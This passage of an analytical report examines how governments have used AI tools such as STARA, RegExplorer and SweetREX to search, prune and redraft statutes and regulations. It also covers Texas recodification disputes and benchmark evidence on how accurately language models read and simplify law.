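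Perry vetoed this bill too, on 29 May 2009. He wrote that people may argue about how to interpret a law's words, "but they may not debate what those words are" (quoted in Whittaker, 2009, *Whatever Happened to SB 2038?*). The bill's Senate sponsor doubted that anyone would try to override the veto. SCOTXblog's *That Jurisdiction Bill… Vetoed* described the bill's support as "wide but not very deep". The rule that decided Fleming's case therefore survives, although buyers have lost the right that Fleming won.

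The vetoed bills and the court's rule differ less often than the quarrel suggests:

| New text | *Bowen* and *Fleming* | Vetoed Texas bills |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, and could bear the old meaning | Old meaning | Old meaning |
| Clear, but with an obvious typographical error | Court corrects the error | Old meaning |
| Clear and different, with no other sign that anyone intended it | New meaning | Old meaning |
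| Clear and different, and the legislature announced the change | New meaning | New meaning |

### Who should bear the cost of a mistake?

Owen's main argument was that if repealed law could override a clear code, the people who have to obey the code could not rely on it. Anyone who wanted to know their rights would have to find the old statute and compare the two. Owen quoted a 1922 Texas decision that called this task "insurmountable" for the average citizen, because the old statutes were scattered through many volumes. Searchable databases have since made the old statutes easier to find, but comparing them with the code still takes legal skill, and it seems unfair to penalise someone for following the only text in force.

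That argument is strongest when an accidental change reduces a burden and someone acts on it, or when restoring the old law would impose a new penalty. It is weaker in *Fleming*, where the company had collected claims from its suppliers. This may have been only a precaution, but it hardly shows that the company trusted the new wording. The Comptroller's published regulation also still directed buyers to the seller.

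Ten legislators raised a different kind of reliance when they told the court that the whole recodification programme would suffer if accidental changes became law. Members who vote for hundreds of pages of tidying rely on the assurance that the policy is the same, because they can't realistically check every section. The procedure in Texas also depends on that assurance. According to the House Research Organization's *HB 4126 bill analysis* (2009), the state constitution exempts nonsubstantive revisions from the rule that a bill may deal with only one subject. If accidental changes take effect, new policy can become law under an exemption meant for bills that don't change policy.

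Opponents of the bills replied that judges must be free to read a clear law as written, and that courts are a check on the legislature. SCOTXblog also objected that the 2009 bill did not explain what would count as "direct express evidence" of intent. People usually look for intent in committee reports and debates, which the Legislature as a whole never votes on. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but a legislature could meet it by listing its intended changes in the Act, as New Zealand did.

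Someone bears the burden of a drafting mistake under either approach. Under the court's rule, whoever benefited from the old law loses out, and the legislature has to repair the new one. The vetoed bills would have put a smaller burden on every reader, because no section would have been safe to read without checking the old law. That burden is easy to overlook because it falls on people who check and find no difference.

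### What this means for a large AI rewrite

Both problems grow with the size of the rewrite. New Zealand's rewrite led to roughly one recommended correction for every 20 pages of the final Act. At that rate, a 10,000-page rewrite would contain about 500 errors of that kind, though the estimate is crude and may be too high or too low for an AI system. Under *Bowen* and *Fleming*, the clearly worded ones would become law on the day the rewrite took effect. People who can pay lawyers to look for these errors are the most likely to find them early.

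A clearly written mistake can be harder for a court to correct than a garbled one. A judge may find a garbled sentence doubtful and go back to the old law, but a clear sentence with the wrong meaning leaves no doubt to resolve. Language models write fluently, so their mistakes are likely to be of the clear kind, and Owen's exception for typographical errors would rarely help. A tool told to shorten a tax code could easily repeat *Fleming*, since it might cut a phrase like "directly to the state."

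A strong presumption in favour of the old meaning would reduce the damage the same errors do in court. But lawyers would have to keep the repealed code at hand for as long as the new one lasted, so a careful reader could have more to read even if the new code were half as long as the old one. If the government ran the tool again ten years later, lawyers might have to trace a doubtful sentence through two repealed versions.

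A legislature can specify which text governs when the two differ, rather than leave the choice to judges. Owen pointed out that Texas could have kept the old article in place and directed that it govern in a conflict. A codification bill before the Texas Legislature (2025) includes a conflict clause, under which any other statute passed in the same session prevails over the codified text. That clause protects other new laws from the codification, but not the repealed laws that the codification replaces. A legislature trying an AI rewrite could let the old text prevail for a fixed period, say five years, while people looked for differences. During those years nobody could safely rely on the new text alone, and any error still undetected at the end would become law.

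## What have governments done to their codes with AI so far?

Governments have mostly used AI to find provisions to delete, and much less to reword the ones they keep. San Francisco, Ohio and Virginia have all cut their codes with some help from software. Admirers have sometimes overstated AI's role in these cuts, and the best-documented programme used it only as a search tool. There is good evidence that AI makes a clean-up easier to start, but very little on whether it can redraft a law without changing its meaning.

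### How San Francisco's search tool works

In November 2024 San Franciscans voted on two rival measures to streamline the city's commissions, although nobody at City Hall knew how many commissions there were. The City Attorney's office suspected that its hand-compiled list was incomplete and turned to RegLab, a Stanford University research group that had built a search tool called STARA (Statutory Research Assistant).

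Keyword searches work badly for this job. The word "commission" appears in thousands of places, most of which only mention a commission created by another section, and many of the bodies are called boards, councils or working groups. Giving the code to a language model in pieces doesn't solve the problem either, because a piece of a statute often makes no sense alone. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a federal provision that begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and goes on to mention a transfer of agencies to "the Corporation". The start of the sentence, higher up in the section, requires the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan covering a list of points. A separate definition identifies the Corporation as the US International Development Finance Corporation. Without the start of the sentence, a reader can't tell that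 the fragment is part of a reporting duty.

STARA gathers this context before a model classifies anything. It splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each unit's place in the hierarchy. It then regroups the units into chunks of roughly 1,000 words, because the researchers found that chunks under 100 words lacked context and chunks over 2,000 were too complex for the model. It attaches the headings above each chunk, the definitions of any terms the chunk uses, the opening words of any sentence split by a list, and any proviso that follows. It also uses the code's cross-references to find material in distant sections. Definitions apply only within a certain range. For example, Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for Chapter 41, so STARA attaches those definitions only to that chapter's provisions.

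The user then describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into step-by-step criteria. A broad keyword filter usually narrows the code to several thousand candidates. With a second prompt, a model applies the criteria to each candidate, gives its reasons and extracts details such as deadlines. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a free Meta model that is modest by 2026 standards, so most of the accuracy probably comes from the preparation.

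The researchers tested STARA against three lists that people had compiled. They measured recall, the share of listed items that the tool found, and precision, the share of the tool's finds that were correct. They estimated precision by checking 50 finds for each search.

| Search | Already listed | Newly found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires (sections of the US Code) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 99.5% | 96% |
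| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 99.8% | 98% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 100% | 94% |

These are strong results, but this measure of recall leaves out any provision that both the tool and the earlier researchers missed. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that the two might miss the same provisions, since both used keywords. Ho and colleagues, who built STARA and worked with the city, give slightly different totals for the commissions, reporting that it found all 113 known ones and more than 30 new ones. San Francisco's *Commission Streamlining Task Force Final Report* later counted 152, a few more than either total, though it may have used a different definition.

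Errors in this kind of search do little harm. If STARA misses an obsolete provision, the law stays as it was. If it flags one by mistake, a reviewing lawyer can reject it, and city attorneys checked every result. The same error rate would be much more worrying in a tool that wrote the new text.

### From 528 reports to an ordinance

The city's lawyers and RegLab next looked for provisions worth removing. They considered fees, contract terms and minimum staffing rules before settling on requirements that city departments write reports. Few other provisions depend on a reporting requirement, so a legislature can usually delete it without rewriting the sections around it, which is much harder to do with a permit requirement.

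STARA found 528 required reports. The supervisors, who are the city's legislators, could change 488 by ordinance. Most of the other 40 were in the city's charter or came from ballot measures. City lawyers then reviewed the 488 with the responsible departments and spent a lot of effort finding people who remembered why a report existed. Some departments discovered duties they had never heard of. Others defended reports that looked obsolete but still served as a check on somebody. The lawyers decided what an ordinance could legally change, and the departments decided which of their own reports to put forward.

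The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) describes the resulting ordinance, which proposed to delete 140 reports and modify 34, for example by making them less frequent or combining several into one. These 174 are 36 per cent of the 488 amendable reports, or 33 per cent of all 528, which is why some accounts give 36 per cent and others a third. One of the reports proposed for deletion concerned zones for newspaper racks, which the city had finished removing. Another, on naming an airport terminal after the politician Harvey Milk, had been due once, in 2018.

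Ho and colleagues report that the work took about two months from conception to proposed legislation. The supervisors then took 13 months to pass it.

Much of the resistance came at the end, when people tried to read the 362-page ordinance. Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, told a committee in June 2026 that the official summary omitted some changes and that she and a colleague sometimes couldn't work out what the text was changing (Mission Local, 2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar resorted to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand it. She agreed with most of what she found but asked whether the city really wanted to stop tracking equal pay for women. The supervisors postponed the vote for two weeks.

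The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that an earlier ordinance had already abolished the equal pay reports Melgar used as an example, so the supervisors removed that section from the package. They also had to rework a section on the cost of street fairs because another ordinance had changed it. An AI search describes the code as it stands on the day of the search, and San Francisco's code had kept changing, as the US Code does while a restatement waits for a vote.

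During the delay, supervisors also restored several reports, including those on sexual harassment complaints and the small businesses the city helps. The police and the district attorney must keep sharing data on domestic violence. The ordinance passed its first reading on 14 July by 7 votes to 4. Seven supervisors voted to adopt it on 21 July, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The final number of deletions is uncertain. Ho and colleagues report that the enacted ordinance deletes or consolidates 174 of the 528 reports, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that it eliminates about 140. Both figures match the June 2025 proposal, but the supervisors then restored some reports. Unless they added other cuts to compensate, the true totals should be a little lower.

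### Tidying or policy?

The four supervisors who voted no didn't object to removing dead text. Mission Local (2026) reported in July that Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected to auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Melgar argued that removing reports can be a policy decision, and Supervisor Shamann Walton wanted the package split up. Calvillo had already warned that she would send similar bills back to the City Attorney to be broken into "bite-sized ordinances".

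Rafael Mandelman, the board's president and the ordinance's sponsor, replied that nobody reads many of these reports, and that staff who skip a pointless one are technically breaking the law. The city's planning department supplied some evidence for this when it found that it wasn't producing about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. One report it did produce, in April 2023, overstated the number of evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40 per cent, and nobody noticed the mistake.

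Ho and colleagues take that mistake as a sign that nobody was reading. It probably is, but a supervisor who cares about evictions could instead ask for a report that somebody checks. Their argument against doing the work one report at a time is better. A 2023 city ordinance meant to reduce reporting burdens removed two reports and created a new one.

The size of the package made the clean-up possible but also made the package hard to scrutinise. Supervisors could amend it, which helped, whereas the fast-track votes that Ho and colleagues propose for Congress would not allow amendments. The surveillance audit is the clearest case of a real change in a bill about "streamlining" and "code cleanup". It appears in the ordinance's title as "surveillance technology audits", but it is number 41 of the 111 subjects of reporting listed there.

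San Francisco's project shows very little about whether AI can rewrite law faithfully, because the city set out to change the law and people wrote the new text. It mainly shows how work can be divided between models and people. A model can find all or nearly all provisions of a certain kind, but deciding whether a provision still matters often requires facts from outside the code.

### Ohio's two million words

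Ohio began earlier, in 2020, with RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte that predates modern language models. Ho and colleagues describe it as a combination of keyword searches, citation mapping and algorithms that group similar sections, although much of how it works is secret.

Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* reports that the office of Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, credited the tool's analysis with removing 2.2 million words of regulations by the end of 2023. Husted said the administrative code was about 17.4 million words long, so the cut was roughly 13 per cent. The state's annual report for 2024 gave the total removed as about 2.3 million words and over 930 rules.

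Both totals make the reform look deeper than it was, because most of what Ohio removed was obsolete or duplicated elsewhere. Of the 930 rules, 517 governed instant lottery games that the state no longer ran, and 179 were duplicate horse-racing rules. Together these made up three quarters of the rules removed but very few of the words. According to Ho and colleagues, nearly all the deleted words came from university policies that the universities publish themselves, and from building and fire codes that the state also publishes elsewhere.

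It isn't clear that finding any of this required AI. Officials identified many of the lottery rules with help from the Lottery Commission, which presumably already knew which games it had discontinued. The most useful change Ho and colleagues describe seems to have come from an agency rather than the software. The tax department got permission to contact taxpayers electronically instead of sending 600,000 pieces of certified mail a year, and the state expected this to save $3.4 million annually.

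Donaldson's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* quotes Husted's answer to this kind of criticism, from a December 2024 interview: "This is work that nobody was doing." He also told Axios that no human being could make sense of the whole code. That is true but slightly beside the point, because nobody needs to understand the whole code to spot a discontinued lottery game. His first claim is harder to dismiss, because the Lottery Commission could have cleared out its own rules years before and hadn't. A tool that produces a list, backed by a politician who wants results, may get a neglected job done even if a clerk could have made the same list. This supports the project, but only partly supports using AI for it.

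The federal health department also used RegExplorer and found nearly 300 broken citations in its regulations. In 2020 it published corrections, most of which updated citations and references. These changes were modest, but they were closer to a nonsubstantive rewrite than anything Ohio did, because a corrected reference usually restores what the drafter meant. The department called the work a first step towards broader reform. Ho and colleagues searched the federal government's official publications for later references to the initiative and found none.

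### Virginia's late pilot

In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia set up an Office of Regulatory Management and told it to cut the state's regulatory requirements by 25 per cent. For three years the work was mostly manual, with coordinators at 66 agencies reading through their regulations provision by provision. The office reports that agencies streamlined about 35 per cent of regulations and cut more than 49 per cent of the text of their guidance documents, which explain the rules but are not rules themselves. It puts the savings at $1.4 billion a year.

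These percentages have different denominators. The target was a share of requirements, the first result is a share of regulations, and the second is a share of the text in guidance. "Streamlined" also covers more than repeal, so the 35 per cent figure doesn't mean that 35 per cent of Virginia's rules were repealed.

Virginia's manual review had essentially met the target by the time the state hired Vulcan Technologies, a startup incorporated about a month earlier, in April 2025. The state therefore can't attribute the main result to AI, although others now cite Virginia as a model of AI-assisted reform. Vulcan has not published its method for classifying provisions, including how it decides that a regulation is "unauthorized" by statute. Ho and colleagues object that this leaves value judgements to an opaque system. They also dislike the company's ambitions, which one founder described as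 helping elected officials to "circumvent delays and consultants and lawyers".

In a 2025 paper for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, two defenders of Virginia's approach, Reeve Bull and Patrick McLaughlin, called the whole system "best-in-class" and recommended it to other states and the federal government. Their case doesn't depend on the AI. The claimed savings are a better measure than a page count, if the estimate is sound. An observer quoted by a local public broadcaster doubted the estimate, because it isn't clear how deleting pages that nobody reads or cares about any more could produce much economic benefit.

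Ho and colleagues instead conclude that the pilot could work because agency staff had already spent three years sorting the rules. That seems right, though they run a rival project and have no special access to Vulcan's method. A state that bought the software without first doing this work would have no staff ready to notice the software's mistakes.

### The federal tools

Federal officials planned to give AI a much larger role. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) previewed a tool that would scan about 200,000 federal rules and flag half of them for elimination. A month later it unveiled SweetREX, a tool built on Google's Gemini model to identify regulatory text that no statute requires.

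"Not required by statute" is a poor test for obsolete text. Congress often lets an agency make rules on a subject without ordering it to make any particular one. A rule made under such a power is lawful and may be exactly what Congress hoped for, but it would fail the test. An administration can have good reasons to repeal it, but the repeal would be a change of policy rather than cleanup, even if the tool correctly found that no statute required the rule.

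The tools also made mistakes. An employee at the Department of Housing and Urban Development told *The Washington Post* that in "a couple places" the AI had misread a correct regulation and marked it as going beyond the statute. We can't calculate an error rate from this because the number of checks is unknown. But checking a rewrite involves the same kind of task, comparing the effects of two legal texts. Because rescission was reportedly the default, such mistakes would make repeal more likely.

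People are supposed to catch these errors before the government acts on them, but they don't always. Another DOGE tool, which reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. By June 2025 officials had cancelled at least two dozen contracts based on its output, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. A contract's value is a single number, which makes it easier to check than a regulation.

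The Department of Transportation wants to use Gemini to draft new regulations. One demonstration produced a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency presents a draft rule to the public, but the notice lacked the text of the rule. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, quotes Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who was shocked by how casually officials talked about the plan. Wallach warned that judges can strike down a rule if the agency has skipped the required procedures.

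The same risk applies to mass repeals. A 1983 Supreme Court decision on the repeal of a car safety rule requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for what it does. An AI tool can write 100,000 explanations quickly, but a court may ask whether anyone at the agency considered them.

By August 2026, Ho and colleagues had gathered evidence on these regulatory tools from a preview, some pilot runs and a demonstration. This evidence shows that the early versions made serious mistakes, but not how much federal law the tools have changed or whether newer models would make the same mistakes.

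### Programmes abroad

Elsewhere, governments have mostly used AI to support the work of making new laws. Britain used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes. According to the government, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies classifies legislative documents with a system called Ulysses. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. In all of these cases, which Stokel-Walker describes, people still write the law itself.

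In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool to look for mistakes in legislation. It flagged a flaw in a draft that let online casinos avoid tax, which was costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since suggested that parliament use AI to check its bills. One success doesn't show how many false alarms such a tool raises, but a drafter can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, so it is far less of a problem than the lost tax.

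In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a plan for an AI system that would help write new laws and propose changes to existing ones. The cabinet predicted that the system would shorten the legislative process by up to 70 per cent. That figure measures only speed, and a faster process could produce worse laws.

### What a reduction target rewards

Officials want a code that people can find their way around and that keeps every rule that matters. Nobody has a way to measure that, so they use word count, which is easy to measure, as a proxy goal.

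The count can fall by millions without changing what anyone has to do. If Ohio deletes one of two copies of its fire code and keeps the other in force, builders must follow the same rules as before, but they can read them in one place. Removing the duplicate is still an improvement, because two copies can come to differ.

A law can also change in meaning while its word count barely changes. New Zealand's drafters replaced "or" with "and" in the definition of a banking group, which made the definition no shorter. Texas dropped "directly to the state" from its refund rule, which cut only four words. Under a target for reducing word count, restoring that phrase would count as a loss, so a drafter working to such a target has a small reason not to restore a qualification that looks redundant.

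Percentage targets add to the pressure when officials set them before reviewing the code. If 15 per cent of a code is dead or duplicated and the target is 25 per cent, officials must cut another 10 per cent of the code from rules that still have an effect. Virginia set its 25 per cent target before its review, and DOGE set its 50 per cent target before its scan. San Francisco's 36 per cent figure came out of its review, and departments kept the other 64 per cent of the 488 amendable reports. Even San Francisco's total of 174 gives equal weight to different kinds of change, since ending the newspaper-rack report and moving a surveillance audit to every five years each count as one.

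People worked to crude targets long before AI, but AI makes the targets easier to meet. A lawyer with a quota has to read a provision before cutting it, and so may notice that it matters. An AI tool can suggest enough cuts to fill any quota in a day or two, with a plausible reason for each, and an understaffed agency will be tempted to accept them.

The market for these tools could make matters worse, because if governments buy whichever product flags more text, other companies will adjust theirs to match. Ho and colleagues want governments to work with research groups instead of buying secret software. That advice favors groups like their own, but their objection to secrecy applies to any supplier, including a university. San Francisco could catch STARA's mistakes because the tool's output included reasons and the city's lawyers checked each result. A buyer who gets only a list of provisions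 to cut can't check the reasoning behind it.

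## How accurately do language models read and redraft statutes?

A model has to read a statute correctly to rewrite it without changing the law. Researchers have tested how well models read statutes, but mostly on models that are now old. They have tested redrafting much less, and the usual scores can miss mistakes that change the law.

### A test built from unemployment insurance

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance scheme within a federal framework, so the states' laws cover the same questions in different words. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months comparing these laws on more than 100 points, and the department publishes the results in about 200 pages of tables. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the 2023 tables into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions with known answers. One question is whether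 people in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

Hariri and Ho also compiled StateCodes, which holds the statutes of all 50 states and the regulations of 45, about 756 million words in total. For each question in the main test, search software picked the five best-matching passages from a state's unemployment law. A model then read the full sections containing those passages and answered yes or no.

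The test covered five models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. Three of them also answered without seeing any law, and were right 54 per cent of the time on average, barely better than a coin toss. When given sections of the law, the models averaged 66 per cent, and the best pairing of model and search method reached 72 per cent. The models mainly got better at noticing provisions that existed. They still often reported provisions that didn't exist, and only 57 per cent of their "yes" answers were correct. Telling them to reason step by step and cite a source raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

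Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand and found that the search software had retrieved the right section in 93 per cent of cases. The models cited that section in only 73 per cent of cases, and about a fifth of the answers that did cite it were wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that finding the right section was not the main difficulty and that better search alone would not have fixed the problem.

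One error concerned the definition of an employer. Colorado's law and the federal law both cover a business that employs somebody on 20 days of the year, each in a different week, and the two texts differ by only a few words. Gemini gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, wrongly finding a difference between equivalent rules. Checking a rewritten statute against the original requires this same kind of comparison.

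All five models date from 2024, and most were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. Nobody appears to have published LaborBench scores for the leading models of 2026, which would probably do much better. Research in this area lags behind model releases. For example, *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) evaluated how well models, including the 2024 releases GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, simplify Vietnamese law.

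### Mistakes in the answer key

The newest LaborBench results come from *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested three research tools on 1,647 of the benchmark's yes-or-no questions. The tools were STARA, the search tool that San Francisco used, and two commercial products advertised as surveying all 50 states' laws within minutes.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
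|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the official tables | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, in many cases because it had found a law on a related subject. For example, when asked which states can recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it cited laws on deducting child support. Lexis's tool missed most of the provisions it was supposed to find.

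STARA's output included 181 provisions that the Department of Labor's tables lacked. The researchers read the statutes and found that 135 of these were correct and had been missed by the department's lawyers. For California, the tables list financial hardship as the only ground for letting someone keep an overpayment, but the state's code also allows it when the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or when the employer induced the overpayment. Michigan's entries had nine such gaps in 31 questions.

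The corrected accuracy of 92 per cent is a little high. The researchers include some of STARA's builders, and as in its earlier tests, they did not look for provisions that both the tool and the human list had missed. They also did not have time to correct the commercial tools' scores. The fair comparison is therefore between the uncorrected scores, which were 83 per cent for STARA and 58 and 64 per cent for the commercial tools, although spot checks suggest that few of the extra provisions Westlaw found were correct.

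The gaps in the tables also matter for judging AI rewrites, because a test that assumes expert work is correct will penalise a model for including something the experts missed. If a model's rewrite differs from a human one, lawyers have to check both against the old statute before deciding which is wrong.

Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors involved rules that had expired but were still printed in the code. Michigan's code still has a formula for weekly benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and STARA included it when asked how the state calculates benefits. The error was partly due to the question, which didn't specify whether expired rules counted. But a model redrafting the code has to make the same choice for every expired rule. Restating the formula without its date would put it back into force, and deleting it may remove the law that governs an old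 claim still in dispute.

Other provisions are easy to misread. Under a Utah law that Afane and colleagues discuss, a person who was overpaid because of an agency's mistake must repay the money but not the agency's attorney fees. If a model shortened this to "the agency may not recover costs caused by its own error," the sentence would sound sensible but might cancel the debt.

### What simplification scores measure

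Most published work on redrafting comes from research on text simplification, which aims to help ordinary people read a document, not to replace it. In *Decode the Law*, Rabbani, Roy and colleagues (2026) introduced SIMPLE-LAW, a collection of more than 6,000 legal passages paired with simpler versions. They tested freely available models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Some worked from prompts alone, while others were fine-tuned (trained further) on the pairs. The fine-tuned models scored significantly better on both simplification and factual consistency.

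The meaning of that result depends on what the scores measure. ROUGE counts the words that a model's version shares with a reference, the simpler version already in the collection. BERTScore also compares the two, but uses a language model to match words with similar meanings. SARI measures what the model kept, added and deleted, and is higher when the reference made the same edits. A fourth score is meant to detect hallucinations, which are statements that the original doesn't support.

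BERTScore and SARI can rate the same text very differently. *BLESS* (2023), a comparison of models on general text simplification, found that small models often copied medical sentences unchanged, which scored well on BERTScore but poorly on SARI. An unchanged copy would be the safest version for a legislature that wants no change in the law.

A simplification can also score high even though it changes the law. The employer rule discussed earlier, slightly shortened, reads: "A business is an employer if it employed someone on at least 20 days in the calendar year, each in a different week." Suppose the reference reads "A business is an employer if it employed someone in at least 20 different weeks of the calendar year", which has the same effect. The table gives two possible simplifications and their scores on the simplest form of ROUGE, which compares single words.

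| Simplification | ROUGE | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "A business is an employer if it employed someone on at least 20 days in the calendar year." | 86% | No |
| "A firm is an employer if it had anybody working for it in 20 or more separate weeks of a calendar year." | 59% | Yes |

A shop that hires an assistant five days a week for the four weeks before Christmas, and employs nobody else all year, has employed someone on 20 days but in only four weeks. The original rule doesn't make the shop an employer, but the higher-scoring simplification does. (Real statutes add a separate test based on wages, which might cover the shop anyway.) BERTScore would probably also score the wrong version higher, because its wording is so close to the reference. A hallucination detector might not flag the error, because the sentence leaves out a condition without inventing anything.

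Researchers at Université Laval in Quebec have tried to build a better score. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) point out in *JUDGEBERT* that ordinary simplification relies on synonyms, which legal language often lacks. In Quebec law, an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" may also move by human force, so replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" would extend a rule to bicycles. They defined preserving legal meaning as conveying the details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

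They then had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms, and asked five law students to rate the results from 1 to 10. The students deducted points for omissions, invented facts, contradictions of the source, and inconsistent terms. Most were reluctant to call any two sentences legally equivalent, so the researchers softened the top rating to require only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved".

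The students hardly agreed with one another. Their ratings scored 0.10 on a statistic where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Three were fairly lenient, while the other two more often judged a simplification to be plainly wrong. This may be partly because the students saw each passage without the rest of the contract and had at most five minutes for it. Beauchemin and colleagues trained their own score, JUDGEBERT, on the average ratings, and it matched human judgement better than earlier scores did. But when two readers in five think a simplification misstates the law, a legislature needs to know why, and an average rating doesn't include their reasons.

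Language models have had trouble even with summaries, which don't replace the text of the law. The Congressional Research Service tried six models for summarizing bills, without success, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. The service's director, Karen Donfried, told the committee that she was not confident in the accuracy of AI models. The service now plans to use AI for smaller steps, such as identifying which bills are about to reach a vote.

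### AI drafts in the House of Representatives

The Office of the Legislative Counsel helps members of the US House draft new bills. It is separate from the Law Revision Counsel's office, which restates the Code. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises Politico's August 2026 interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the drafting office. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT, and one adviser to the office said its lawyers take longer to repair such a draft than to write the bill from scratch.

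Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether a benefit should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The choice can greatly change the value of the benefit. For someone who pays tax at 22 per cent, a $1,000 credit cuts the tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction cuts it by $220. An exclusion leaves certain income out of taxable income, and a grant can reach people who owe no tax.

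Another person gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, warned that wrong citations would put "thousands of bugs" into the law. Congressional aides who use chatbots also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the tools occasionally invent bills.

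Not all of these errors would carry over to a nonsubstantive rewrite. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices before anyone wrote the text. A staffer who asks a chatbot for a bill can get finished text without facing those questions, leaving the model to guess the answers. In a rewrite, the old statute already specifies a credit or a deduction, so the model only has to preserve that choice. A model told to use plain words could still change "tax credit" to "tax break". Mistakes in definitions and citations are more dangerous in a rewrite than in a single bill, because merging and renumbering sections can affect thousands of references.

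The office's workload has grown, but it is unclear from the figures how much of the growth is due to AI. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) told a House subcommittee that requests in the first 60 days of the new Congress were up 72 per cent on the previous one, from 3,271 to 5,623. Over the first 13 months the rise was only 5.7 per cent, from 21,979 to 23,239, according to Burke's March 2026 testimony, as cited by The Next Web. Much of the early jump therefore seems to have come from requests arriving sooner. The longer upward trend also began before ChatGPT, which appeared near the end of the 2021–22 Congress. Members introduced 9,709 bills in that Congress, up from 6,536 in the Congress of 2015–16.

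Burke wrote in March that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether a person or a computer wrote it, often takes much longer to review. The office's lawyers have also become less experienced, and by March 58 per cent of them had worked there for less than ten years.

Interviews can show what kinds of mistakes occur, but they are a poor way to learn how often. Nobody has counted the AI drafts or compared their errors with those in drafts that congressional staff wrote themselves. The lawyers may also remember the bad drafts and never learn that a good one came from a chatbot, since staff often don't disclose their use of AI. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

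Review by the House's drafting office may not catch everything. In 2025 the office introduced a "formatting only" service for people who already have a text and don't want legal advice. The aim was to save time for harder work, which is reasonable. But a member can now introduce a chatbot's draft that the office's lawyers have formatted and not legally reviewed, and its professional layout may make it look as if they had reviewed it.

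### New Zealand's narrower experiment

New Zealand's drafting office, the Parliamentary Counsel Office, gave AI the smaller job of drafting the notes that explain each clause of a bill. These notes are hardest to write for amendment bills, because a clause that replaces a few words is hard to understand until the drafter reads it alongside the Act it amends. The office asked the technology company Catalyst to build a prototype for these bills.

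To keep the model's role as small as possible, the prototype used ordinary software to parse the bill and the Act, which New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office already stores in a structured format, and used the model only to write the summaries. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI* describes tests of models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. These models are small by the standards of commercial chatbots, but the office wanted to keep its unpublished bills in New Zealand. Catalyst also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 examples of the country's legislation.

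When models received a whole bill at once, their drafts needed too much correction. Clearer instructions helped with simple amendments, but models could manage large, complex bills only by working on one clause at a time. According to an account on Apolitical, a website for public servants, larger models usually wrote better notes but made mistakes that were harder to catch. In response, Catalyst let drafters compare several versions of a note so they would be less inclined to accept the first.

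Neither account gives an error rate, and Catalyst was describing its own work. The office did not measure time savings, though one of its senior managers said halving the time needed for a note would count as success. The trial offers a practical lesson about splitting up the work, but a rewrite would have to apply it carefully. An explanatory note can treat each clause separately, but a model that rewrites a code clause by clause may replace the same old term with different words in different places, and courts tend to read meaning into such differences.

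### A chatbot or a drafting system?

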